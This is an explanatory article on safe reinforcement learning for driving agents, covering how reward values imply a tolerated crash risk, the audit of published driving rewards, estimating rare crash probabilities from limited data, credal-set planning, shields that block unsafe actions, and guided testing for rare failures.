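# Why reinforcement learning agents accept small crash risks, and how shields change the risk tolerance they need

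## What do a learning agent, a crash risk and a shield consist of?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that have earned more reward. Engineers have applied the method to board games, driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, explains that an agent may choose harmful actions while it explores and may keep choosing them after it has learned.

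A crash is any outcome the designer counts as catastrophic, such as a collision or a fall, and it usually ends the attempt. One way to reduce crashes is to add a shield, a separate component that blocks actions it classifies as too dangerous.

### The task as a Markov decision process

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving task small enough to work through by hand. The map is a grid of 11 by 13 cells, 64 of them open to traffic. A car moves one cell at a time in four directions and stays in place if a wall blocks it. Six of the open cells form a block of hazards, three rows by two columns, on the direct road to the target. Each time the car enters a hazard cell, it crashes with probability 0.1. The direct road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, while a detour takes 26 steps and avoids them all.

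The standard way to write such a task down is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- the states, here the cells of the map plus a state for having crashed;
- the actions, here the four moves;
- for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state;
- the rewards, here −1 for each step, a further +40 for reaching the target, and −8 for a crash in place of the step cost.

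"Markov" means the probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The third hazard cell on the road is as dangerous as the first, however the car got there. If worn tyres made a crash more likely, tyre wear would have to be part of the state.

On the driving map, the car always goes where the agent steers it, and the danger is in the cells. In other MDPs, chance affects the movement itself. In one grid world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent on a slippery tile slides sideways with probability 0.1. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for ending up in lava. The Communications of the ACM article uses a drone that heads north but is sometimes pushed north-east by the wind, into a building. In all these cases, the MDP has entries that list the possible next states and the probability of each.

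In this model, a crash is an ordinary state that gives the agent a low reward on entry and that the agent cannot leave. Only the model's numbers, such as that reward, can make a crash worse than a slow journey.

### Policy, return and expected return

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For 64 cells, it could be a table with one move per cell. In larger tasks, a neural network replaces the table. A policy can also assign probabilities to several actions and choose one at random according to those probabilities.

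The return is the total reward over one run of the task, such as one drive. The detour takes 26 steps at −1 each and earns 40, so its return is always 14. A car that gets through on the direct road has a return of 40 − 8 = 32. A car that crashes on the third step gets −2 for the first two steps and −8 for the crash, for a return of −10.

Many definitions of the return also include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

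G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount as an assumption that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. The driving map has no discount, so its return is the sum of the rewards.

The direct road gives different returns on different days, so an agent needs one number per policy to rank them. The usual choice is the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by probability. Murphy describes this as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle, the rule from decision theory that a rational choice is the one with the best average outcome.

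The average for the direct road takes a few lines of arithmetic, if the hazards lie on the third, fourth and fifth steps. Out of 1,000 drives, about 100 crash in the first hazard cell. Of the 900 cars left, 90 crash in the second, and of the remaining 810, 81 crash in the third. That leaves 729 arrivals:

| Outcome | Drives in 1,000 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in the first hazard cell | 100 | −10 |
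| Crash in the second | 90 | −11 |
| Crash in the third | 81 | −12 |
| Arrival | 729 | 32 |

The total is 20,366, or about 20.4 per drive, which matches the figure Löhr and colleagues give. No single drive returns 20.4, but a road on which every car arrived safely with exactly that return would get the same score, because an average doesn't depend on how the outcomes are spread around it.

### Learning the average from experience

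An agent that knew the whole MDP could calculate the best policy without driving. Usually it doesn't know the probabilities, so it has to estimate expected returns from what happens when it drives.

A common method estimates, for each pair of state and action, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action there and acts well afterwards. The return from one state equals the next reward plus the return from the state after it. So after every step, the agent adds the reward it has just received to its estimate for the new state, and moves its estimate for the previous state and action a small part of the way towards that sum. On the driving map, the last move before the target comes to be worth 39, the move before it 38, and so on back along the road.

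Crashes affect the estimates in the same way. Suppose the estimate for driving into a hazard cell is 30 and the agent corrects its estimates by a tenth of the error each time. A crash gives a reward of −8 and nothing more, so the estimate falls from 30 to 26.2. Later safe entries raise it again. After many visits, it stays close to the average of the good and bad outcomes, weighted by how often each has occurred.

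An agent has to try an action to learn about it, so designers make it explore, which means sometimes taking actions that do not look best at the time. Exploring on a real road can cause crashes. The agents of Löhr and colleagues instead learn offline, planning from a fixed set of recorded observations and driving only afterwards. The records contain 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell but between 1 and 50 of each hazard cell, depending on the version of the experiment. The simplest of these agents divides the number of crashes in each cell by the number of entries, treats the result as the cell's true crash probability, and works out the route with the highest expected return.

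The agent maximises an estimate of the expected return, whether it learns on the road or from records. The quality of that estimate depends on which crashes happened to be in the data.

### Three numbers for one danger

"The chance of a crash" can mean three different things.

The true crash probability is a property of the environment, and it is 0.1 for each hazard cell. For a whole route or policy, the crash probability q is the chance that the run ends in a crash. On the direct road, q is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. Löhr and colleagues know these values because they wrote them into the simulator, but nobody knows the true values for a real road.

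The training frequency is the share of crashes in the data the agent learned from. When the data are few, it can differ widely from the true crash probability. Four entries into a hazard cell can produce a frequency of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, but not 0.1. The frequency also varies by chance between datasets, so Löhr and colleagues repeated their experiment with 150 random seeds and drew fresh data for each. If an agent learns on the road, its training record mixes clumsy early attempts with later ones, so the number of crashes per training run does not measure how often the finished policy will crash.

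The deployment frequency is the share of runs that end in a crash once the policy is in use. The driving experiment simulates 1,000 drives on each agent's chosen route, using the true probabilities. The direct road should produce about 271 crashes, give or take about 14. The deployment frequency depends heavily on the policy. A car that always takes the detour never crashes on this map, so its record can't be used to estimate how dangerous the hazard cells are.

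More data bring the training frequency closer to the true probability, as long as road conditions stay the same. Löhr and colleagues point out that conditions in deployment may differ from those in training. If the road has iced over since someone collected the data, the true probability has changed, and even a million old observations would only give a precise estimate of the old probability.

### Caution in the objective and caution in the allowed actions

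Two cars can take the detour every day for different reasons. One designer changed what the agent maximises by raising the crash penalty (c), the amount a crash subtracts from the reward, until the detour had the higher expected return. The other left the rewards alone and restricted what the agent can do by disabling every move into a hazard cell. The two driving records are identical, but the second agent's own estimates may still rank the direct road higher.

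*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts research on safe learning into three approaches: shaping the reward to favor safe actions, adding a separate cost function that constrains the policy, and blocking unsafe actions as they come up. The first two change the problem that training solves, while blocking leaves the reward unchanged and restricts which actions the agent can take.

Experiments can vary the agent's caution and the shield's separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields on a slippery corridor with a pit and on two drone-delivery maps, using three agents for each. A "greedy" agent optimises the original reward and disregards safety. A "timid" agent is trained on rewards modified to favour safe choices. The third agent picks uniformly at random from the available actions. The shield is the only source of caution for the greedy and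 random agents.

If the objective puts a finite penalty on crashing, a large enough gain can outweigh it. The implied risk tolerance (t) measures how cautious the objective is. It is the crash probability at which a risky option and a safe one score equally under the objective. When a shield blocks an action, the agent cannot take it, however large the reward.

### The shield

The agent proposes an action, such as a turn into a hazard cell. The shield compares the risk of that action, in that state, with the level it allows. If the risk is acceptable, the action passes through unchanged; otherwise the shield replaces it with a safer one. The environment receives only the checked action, moves the car, and returns the new state and the reward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe this arrangement and an alternative in which the shield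 comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. In both, the shield uses a model of the task and a statement of what must not happen. It has to check more than the next step, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. It works without information about the 40 points for arriving, and Alshiekh and colleagues stress this separation of safety from performance. A shield can operate both during learning and afterwards, as the one in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

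For the agent, a fixed shield and the environment together form a new MDP with fewer available actions. The agent still maximises its expected return, but only over the actions the shield allows, some of which may still carry risk.

The remaining questions are why a capable learner accepts rare disasters even when it has estimated their probability well, and how strongly its reward must still discourage risk once a shield has removed the worst options.

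## When does the reward itself make a crash risk worth taking?

An agent can have the exact value of every probability in its task and still choose a route on which it crashes about once in seven drives. It does so when its total gain from successful drives exceeds its total loss from crashes. Before training, a designer can calculate from the rewards and route lengths how much risk the reward makes worthwhile.

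### A shortcut and a detour

Löhr and colleagues repeat their driving experiment on a larger map, a grid of 100 by 120 cells with 8,126 of them open to traffic. The car can now also move diagonally. A belt of 329 hazard cells, twelve rows deep, stretches across the pass between two irregular obstacles. The crash probability per hazard cell is 0.012, roughly an eighth of the probability on the small map. The shortcut through the pass takes 91 steps and crosses 12 hazard cells. The shortest safe detour, around the left obstacle, takes 136 steps.

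Each step again gives a reward of −1, but reaching the goal now gives +300 and a crash gives −40. A car gets through all twelve hazard cells with probability 0.988¹², or about 0.865, so the shortcut's crash probability q is about 0.135.

| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 91 | 136 |
| Crash probability | 0.135 | 0 |
| Return on arrival | 209 | 164 |
| Average return after a crash | about −85 | none |
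| Expected return | 169.4 | 164 |

Löhr and colleagues give the two expected returns but not the average return of runs that crash, which can be calculated from their numbers. Arrivals contribute 0.865 × 209, or 180.8, to the shortcut's average return. That average is 169.4, so the crashes must average about −85, which is the penalty of 40 plus one point for each of the roughly 45 steps driven before the crash.

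Over 1,000 drives, the shortcut saves 45 steps on each of 865 arrivals, a gain of about 38,900 points over the detour. The other 135 cars crash, and each scores about 249 points less than it would have on the detour, a loss of about 33,500. The net gain is 5,400 points, or 5.4 per drive. An agent that maximises expected return therefore takes the shortcut, and in the simulations of Löhr and colleagues it crashes in about 13% of drives.

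The agent has acted correctly given its reward, but whether the result is acceptable depends on what the crash represents. A warehouse operator who loses a few minutes each time a robot bumps into a shelf might accept 135 bumps in 1,000 trips. Nobody would accept that rate for a car with passengers, and a designer who set the penalty at 40 may not have noticed that the reward permits it.

### The implied risk tolerance

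The break-even point takes three returns to calculate. Let W be the return when the risky option succeeds, L the return when it ends in a crash, and S the return of the safe option. The risky option has an expected return of (1 − q)W + qL. Setting this equal to S and solving for q gives the implied risk tolerance:

t = (W − S) / (W − L)

The numerator is how much more a successful gamble returns than playing safe, and the denominator is the difference in return between a successful gamble and a crash. On the large map, the tolerance t is (209 − 164) / (209 + 85), or about 0.153. The shortcut's crash probability of 0.135 is below that, so the agent takes it. The margin is small enough that raising each hazard cell's crash probability from 0.012 to 0.014 would give the detour the higher expected return. On the small map from the same paper, the tolerance is 0.42, and the direct road's crash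 probability is 0.27.

The designer can lower the tolerance by raising the crash penalty c. With the other rewards unchanged, t is about 45 / (254 + c):

| Crash penalty (c) | Implied risk tolerance (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7% |
| 40 | 15.3% |
| 80 | 13.5% |
| 4,250 | 1% |
| 44,700 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 45 million | 1 in a million |

At a penalty of about 80, the agent's tolerance equals the shortcut's crash probability, and any higher penalty makes the agent take the detour. But a penalty just above 80 would not be enough on a similar map with a slightly safer belt, where the agent would take the shortcut again and crash in, say, 12% of drives. A designer who wants the agent to refuse every crash risk above 1 in 1,000 when the shortcut saves 45 steps needs a penalty of about 44,700, more than a thousand times the original.

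Even with no crash penalty, the agent would turn down a shortcut with a 20% crash risk, because a crash forfeits the 300 points for arriving. Adding the penalty of 40 lowers the highest crash risk the agent accepts by only 2.4 percentage points, even though the penalty is 40 times the step cost.

The other rewards matter as much as the penalty. Raising the goal reward from 300 to 3,000 would make this agent more cautious, lowering its tolerance to about 1.5%, because both routes lead to the goal and only a crash loses the reward. Doubling the step cost raises the tolerance to about 36%. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves it unchanged. A reader can therefore infer very little from a crash penalty quoted on its own. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) criticizes the driving literature on these grounds, noting that a hand-set collision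 penalty is often hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other rewards.

The tolerance also depends on the safe alternative, so the same agent can be much more reckless where the only safe route is a poor one. If the detour on the large map took 100 steps instead of 136, the shortcut would save only 9 steps and the tolerance would drop to about 3%, even with the same rewards.

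### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied this calculation to rewards that researchers had used to train driving agents. They took it from utility theory, the formal study of rational choice. Given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, there is some probability of the good outcome at which a rational agent is indifferent between gambling on the good and bad outcomes and taking the middling one for certain. Knox and colleagues call this probability the indifference point. The implied risk tolerance is 1 minus the indifference point.

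For driving, the good outcome is a completed drive, the middling outcome is a car that stays parked, and the bad outcome is a drive that goes well until a crash halfway to the destination. The indifference point shows how dangerous a driver must be before staying parked has a higher expected reward than driving. People make a similar judgement when they decide not to drive in severe weather.

The survey covers 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues when they began. They arbitrarily picked 10 to reconstruct in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and task, so they got the missing details of the others by writing to the authors. They could test nine of the ten, because a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth.

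Seven of the nine rewards give a higher return to the drive that ends in a certain crash than to the parked car. For example, the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress. On an assumed route of 1 km, a car that crashes halfway has collected 500 points for distance and 3 for speeding up. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and at most 0.00002 for the damage. The parked car gets 0. The formula gives a tolerance of about 2, and since no probability exceeds 1, parking is never the better choice under this reward, however high the crash risk. One of the seven rewards comes from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards.

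The two rewards that pass this check come from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and Isele and colleagues' study of road junctions. Both penalise time and collisions but don't reward distance.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive | Implied risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | above 100% |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% |
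| LeTS-Drive | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% |

The crash return used here for LeTS-Drive is about −2,342. The journal version prints −515.71, which would give a tolerance of 18%, but that figure omits the part of the collision penalty that grows with speed. The corrected value reproduces the 3.8% tolerance that Knox and colleagues used, so the error does not affect their conclusion.

A tolerance of 3.8% per drive is less cautious than it may sound, because a drive in the LeTS-Drive task is only about 40 metres long. At the break-even point, the car completes about 25 drives for each one that ends in a crash, or one crash per 1.02 km. With the reward of Isele and colleagues, whose route is about 20 metres long, the break-even point is one crash per 0.11 km.

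Knox and colleagues compare these distances with police-reported collisions among American drivers. As a rough lower bound on what society tolerates, they estimate the crash rate of a drunk 16- to 17-year-old by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Under LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still score as well as a parked car.

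The inputs to this comparison are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths for several papers, and they ignored discounting, although nearly all of the papers used it in training. The parked car's return also depends on how long it stands there. Isele and colleagues stop a run after 20 seconds at open junctions and after 60 seconds where something blocks the view. Using the longer limit and changing nothing else raises the tolerance from 16.5% to about 35%. Such choices can shift a result by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a gap of a factor of 2,000.

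The audit measures how much crash risk the reward makes worth taking, not how often the trained cars crashed. A car trained on the CARLA reward may still learn to avoid collisions, because a completed drive earns twice as much as one that ends halfway. The danger arises when the agent can't complete the drive safely and has to choose between risking a crash and a safe option that earns little reward.

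### Where the numbers come from

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum of several terms, then adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. A collision penalty chosen this way worked with a particular algorithm, simulator and amount of training, but nobody derived it from an acceptable crash rate.

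*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) also follows this practice. It assigns collisions a large penalty so that avoiding them "dominates all other driving objectives during learning", and sets its reward values by "empirical fine-tuning". Whether a penalty dominates depends on the returns of whole drives. The penalty of 40 on the large map is forty times the cost of a step, but it is still too small to keep the car out of the hazard belt.

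Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money instead, so the weights don't have to be guessed. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, the figure agencies use to weigh small changes in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Suppose each step on the large map took a minute and the passenger valued an hour at $20. The shortcut would save 45 minutes, worth $15. At $11.6 million per life, that saving justifies a fatal crash risk of about 1.3 in a million, which corresponds to a crash penalty of about 35 million.

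Real crashes vary in severity, and most kill no one, so a serious attempt at designing the reward would need a separate penalty for each kind. Penalties for other parts of driving are harder to set. Knox and colleagues point out that breaking the law can lead to fines, time in court or even prison, and there is no obvious way to weigh these against each other.

### The argument for a small penalty

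Some designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An agent crashes often early in training, so if the penalty is very high, the learning algorithm may correctly estimate that driving with the current policy would earn less reward than staying parked. The agent then stays parked and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

Suppose the car on the large map could also stay parked until a limit of 350 steps, for a return of −350, and that a half-trained agent crashes halfway through 10% of its drives, even on the detour. Driving then returns about 137 on average with a crash penalty of 40, but about −4,330 with a penalty of 44,700, which is far worse than parking. With the larger penalty, driving returns more than parking only if the agent crashes on less than about 1.1% of its drives.

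Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, describe how an agent can learn to stay still during training. At first, the agent acts at random and is much more likely to hit the edge of the road than to reach its goal. Nearly all the feedback is negative, so the algorithm makes the actions that led to it less likely, including pressing the accelerator. The agent may end up frozen on the road. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, also chose not to rank progress last among their driving objectives, because with too little weight on progress, the agent might learn never to move.

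Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real but reject the conclusion. They note that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend enough random exploration early on for the agent to find the goal a few times. Both measures help the agent through early training without changing the final objective.

Knox and colleagues also object that the penalty that keeps a beginner driving depends on how badly the beginner drives. As the agent improves, the same penalty becomes too lenient, so a penalty chosen for early training leaves the designer with an objective that suits a bad driver. They propose to set the true reward first, with a crash tolerance that would be acceptable on a real road. Training then starts with a small collision penalty and gradually raises it to its true value as the agent improves. On the large map, the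 penalty could start at 40 and reach 44,700 only once the agent rarely crashes.

This separates the objective from the teaching method, and it answers the argument for leaving the final penalty small. But Knox and colleagues only propose it, and they leave showing that agents can learn from such strict rewards to future research.

### When waiting costs more than crashing

The agent in the shortcut example risks a crash for a gain, but an agent may also crash on purpose to avoid a loss. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose road is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait for as long as the obstacle stayed there. The agent receives a small penalty for every moment without progress. If the wait is long enough, those penalties add up to more than the penalty for a collision, so the agent gets a higher return by driving into the obstacle. Abouelazm and colleagues,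 building on Knox and colleagues, present this as an illustration of a badly designed reward, not as a recorded run.

Isele and colleagues give their agent a penalty of 0.01 for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, so waiting 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds, is penalized as much as a crash. Some delivery vans block the road for longer than that. The agent never faces such a wait in training because the runs stop after 60 seconds at most. If an engineer removed the time limit and kept the reward, a collision would earn a higher reward than waiting on any road that stayed blocked for more than 200 seconds.

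Each second of expected delay lowers S, the return of the safe option, but leaves the crash penalty unchanged, so the risk tolerance rises. It reaches 100% when waiting and crashing have the same return. At much shorter delays, the agent will already accept a risky manoeuvre around the obstacle that it would have rejected if the road were about to clear.

Abouelazm and colleagues argue that changing the weights may ease the problem without solving it, because a penalty at the moment of collision doesn't penalize the dangerous driving beforehand. Their own reward adds a penalty that grows as the car gets too close to other vehicles or obstacles, given their speeds. It also has no penalty for runs that time out, so that a car can wait at a junction for others to pass.

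In the lightest traffic tested in the CARLA simulator, agents trained to cross junctions without traffic lights collided in 35.5% of runs without the new risk term and 19.6% with it. In the heaviest traffic, they collided in 62.7% and 38.8% of runs, respectively. The improvement is substantial, but the results can't show how many of the remaining collisions came from risks that the reward made worth taking and how many the agent failed to avoid.

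The new reward still penalises waiting, because one of its terms penalises any difference from a desired speed. With the published weights, a stationary car loses 0.125 per step. A collision at almost zero speed carries a penalty of 25, which equals the penalty for 200 steps of waiting. To rule out the deliberate collision entirely, a designer has to remove every penalty for waiting or make the crash penalty larger than the total penalty for the longest possible wait.

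### A lenient reward and few crashes

Cornelisse and colleagues show why a high tolerance for crash risk doesn't have to produce many crashes. They train simulated road users, which developers need for testing self-driving cars. The agents learn by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the controlled cars in a scene and learn together. The scenes come from recorded traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each scene lasts 9 seconds, or 91 steps, and each controlled car has to reach the spot where its human counterpart ended up.

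An agent gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A parked car that is not already at its goal gets 0. If a crash ended the run, the implied crash tolerance, compared with parking, would be 1 / 1.75, or 57%. But the run continues after a crash, so if a collision is penalized only once, an agent can collide, carry on to the goal and finish with 0.25. The reward would then fail the first check of Knox and colleagues, because a drive that is certain to include a crash would score higher than staying parked.

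Discounting makes the result somewhat less extreme. Cornelisse and colleagues train with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the reward for a goal reached after 90 steps to about 0.40 and the penalty for a collision halfway there to about 0.48. On a drive that long, parking would score slightly better than driving with a certain collision, but the tolerance would still be about 85%.

The trained agents nevertheless crash rarely. In 10,000 scenes not seen in training, an average of 99.81% of the agents in each scene reached their goals and 0.44% collided. Excluding cars that start right next to their goals, the collision rate is 0.5%. In 9-second scenes, that is about one crash every 30 minutes of driving, as Cornelisse and colleagues also report. Leading models trained to imitate recorded drivers collide in 5 to 6% of scenes.

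The formula explains how an agent can have a tolerance above 50% but a collision rate of only 0.5%. The recorded human drivers reached these same spots within 9 seconds, almost always without a collision, so a safe drive to the goal usually exists. Without discounting, that drive returns 1, as much as a risky drive that succeeds. The gain from taking the risk, W − S, is then zero, and so is the tolerance. A penalty of 0.75 is enough to make the agent avoid collisions, because it gains nothing by risking one. The tolerance of 57% applies only if the alternative is to miss the goal.

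Discounting complicates this slightly because it makes reaching the goal sooner worth more. Suppose a safe drive reaches the goal at step 60 and a riskier one at step 50. Saving those ten steps, or one second, is worth a collision risk of roughly 10% if the collision would happen at step 25 and would not delay the car. The low collision rate suggests that the agents seldom faced this choice.

On this account, crashes should become more common when time is short, and Cornelisse and colleagues found that they do. When the goal is far away and the agent has only 91 steps to reach it, the agent tries to squeeze past other cars and through narrow lanes. It collides and leaves the road more often in these scenes than in scenes with closer goals.

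Agents with distant goals also drive farther and have more chances to make a mistake, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were trading risk for reward. Many failures had other causes. Agents left the road at roundabouts and tight corners, which are rare in the training data, and collided in crowded junctions where cars had to give way to one another. Cornelisse and colleagues report results for only one collision penalty. Training on the same scenes with several penalties would show how many of the crashes come from the reward.

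One crash every 30 minutes is also far worse than human performance. At an average speed of 30 km/h, it would mean one crash every 15 km. Cornelisse and colleagues cite an estimate that human drivers in San Francisco crash once every 24,800 km.

A designer may want a lenient reward for simulated traffic, since a self-driving car should also be tested against careless drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) draws each agent's collision penalty at random between 0 and 3, and adds a tenth of the speed at impact. Reaching the goal is again worth 1. If a slow collision ended the run and the smaller reward terms were left out, the crash risk an agent would tolerate before parking became the better choice would range from 100% for the most reckless agents to 25% for the most careful. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) also randomises the weights of most reward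 terms and gives them to the model as inputs, to fill the simulated roads with different kinds of drivers.

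## Why does an agent take risks it has hardly seen?

An agent may take a dangerous shortcut even when its designer has set the crash penalty correctly. The agent multiplies the penalty by an estimated crash probability, and if the training data contain no crash, the simplest estimate is zero. The product is then zero, so a penalty of 44,700 does not discourage the shortcut, and raising it to 45 million would not help.

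### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a shortcut ends in a crash once in 1,000 drives on average. If many agents each drive it 1,000 times, about 37% of them will have no crashes (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), another 37% will have exactly one, and the remaining 26% will have two or more. The observed crash frequency is right on average, but more than a third of the agents would learn from data in which the shortcut looks perfectly safe.

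Having several routes to choose from makes this worse, because the agent picks the one with the best record. If ten shortcuts are equally dangerous and each has been driven 1,000 times, the chance that at least one has no recorded crashes is about 99%.

By a statistical rule of thumb, n drives without a crash rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash probabilities above about 3/n. If the true probability were 3/n, n drives in a row would all be safe only about 5% of the time. After 1,000 safe drives, the risk could still be 0.3%. A designer who wants to confirm that a route meets a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 drives without a crash, and a tolerance of one in a million takes about 3 million.

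Measuring the probability takes far more runs than bounding it. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs needed for a relative error e:

N = (1 − q) / (q × e²)

For a crash probability of 0.001 and an error of 1%, N is about ten million, and *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) gives the same figure. The precision depends on the number of crashes rather than the number of drives. Ten million drives contain about 10,000 crashes, and a count of that size typically varies by about 100, or 1%. Even then, about a third of such estimates would be off by more than 1%. Estimating a failure probability of one in a billion with an error below 10% takes about 100 billion runs.

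A designer rarely needs that much precision. A thousand drives are usually enough to tell a risk of 0.001 from one of 0.01. Precision matters when the risk is close to the agent's tolerance, as on the large map, where the shortcut's crash probability was 0.135 and the tolerance was 0.153. It takes about 1,400 drives on that shortcut to reduce the typical error in the estimated crash probability to half the gap between those two numbers.

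### Three agents with the same records

Löhr and colleagues use a small driving map to separate crashes caused by the reward from crashes caused by a poor estimate. They vary k, the number of recorded entries into each hazard cell, from 1 to 50 between versions of the experiment. If the true crash probability is 0.1, a hazard cell has no recorded crashes 43% of the time after 8 entries, 12% after 20 and 0.5% after 50.

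Three agents plan a route from these records:

- The expected-return agent is the simple planner described earlier, which takes the observed crash frequencies at face value.
- The tail agent uses the same frequencies but maximises the average return over the worst tenth of drives, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR).
- The credal agent also plans for the worst tenth, but it considers every crash probability that the records leave plausible and prepares for the least favourable. Statisticians call such a collection of plausible probabilities a credal set.

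The expected-return agent took the road through the hazards in nearly every dataset and crashed in 27% of drives. Better data would not have stopped it, since the direct road has the higher expected return. Its estimation errors mostly lowered its return, which averaged 19.1, compared with 20.4 for the direct road. When k was small, it avoided any hazard cell with a recorded crash, although that cell was no more dangerous than the others. In some datasets it therefore took a 10-step route through a fourth hazard cell, and in a few it took the detour.

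Given the true probabilities, the tail agent would reject the direct road. More than a tenth of drives on that road crash, so the worst tenth are all crashes. But if the data contain no crashes in the cells along the road, the agent calculates that even the worst tenth of drives will return 32, so it takes that road. Its objective is cautious enough, but its estimated crash probabilities are too low. On the larger map, where each hazard cell is much less dangerous, this agent needed 167 observations of each hazard cell before it took the safe route in every dataset.

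The credal agent never crashed, whatever the value of k.

To build the credal set for a cell, Löhr and colleagues take each possible crash probability and calculate how likely it would make the observed record. They divide this likelihood by the likelihood under the best-fitting probability, which is the observed crash frequency, and keep the probability in the set if the ratio is at least 0.15. For example, a crash probability of 0.21 would produce eight safe entries in a row about 15% of the time, so it barely stays in the set after such a record.

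| Record of one cell | Observed frequency | Plausible crash probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No crash in 1 entry | 0% | 0 to 85% |
| No crash in 8 | 0% | 0 to 21% |
| No crash in 20 | 0% | 0 to 9% |
| No crash in 1,000 | 0% | 0 to 0.19% |
| 1 crash in 8 | 12.5% | 0.8 to 44% |
| 5 crashes in 50 | 10% | 4 to 20% |

The ranges for clean records come from Löhr and colleagues, and those in the last two rows come from applying their formula to other records. The set stays wide when there is little data because many different probabilities could easily have produced a short record. For a clean record, its upper end is about 1.9/n. A cut-off of 0.05 instead of 0.15 would raise this to the rule of thumb's 3/n.

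Small uncertainties add up along a route. After 20 safe entries into each of three hazard cells, their combined plausible crash probability is as high as 25%, and after 50 each it is still about 11%. Uncertainty also adds up on the detour, where the 25 intermediate cells have a combined worst-case crash probability of 4.6% even after 1,000 safe observations each. Löhr and colleagues note that the agent prefers the detour only if those cells are sampled often enough. An agent with few observations of every route would have none that looked safe.

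The zero crash rate also has a drawback that doesn't show up on this map, because the seldom-driven road really is dangerous. If the hazard cells had been harmless, the credal agent would still have taken the detour after a few safe entries, giving up 18 points per drive.

### Searching for failures that random tests miss

Testing a finished agent on random situations has the same problem. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) consider a car company that thinks one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying.

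In one experiment by Uesato and colleagues, an agent controlled a simulated humanoid and had to stand without falling. After nearly 300,000 training runs, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester would need more than 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the training took. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the agent saved during training. Even after 500,000 random test runs, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester could not tell which was the most reliable.

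Their alternative concentrates the tests on difficult starting conditions. A neural network learns to predict how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting posture or, in a driving task, on a given track. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide examples, so the network learns from failures recorded during training, when the agent was weaker. The tester then draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

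| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |

For the typical agent, the search needed 198 times fewer runs in the driving task and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task. The speedup was smaller because the network also needs training. On the humanoid, the whole procedure was 61 times faster than random testing.

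The last two rows of the table show how many runs are needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence. The gains there are smaller because the tester must cover every kind of failure in proportion, instead of finding just one. The tester does this with importance sampling. Suppose 1% of starting conditions are hard, and the agent fails from 10% of those but never from the others. The true failure rate is 0.001. A tester who uses hard starts in half of the runs sees a failure in 5% of all runs. Hard starts are now 50 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts as one fiftieth of a failure, and 5% divided by 50 gives the true rate of 0.001.

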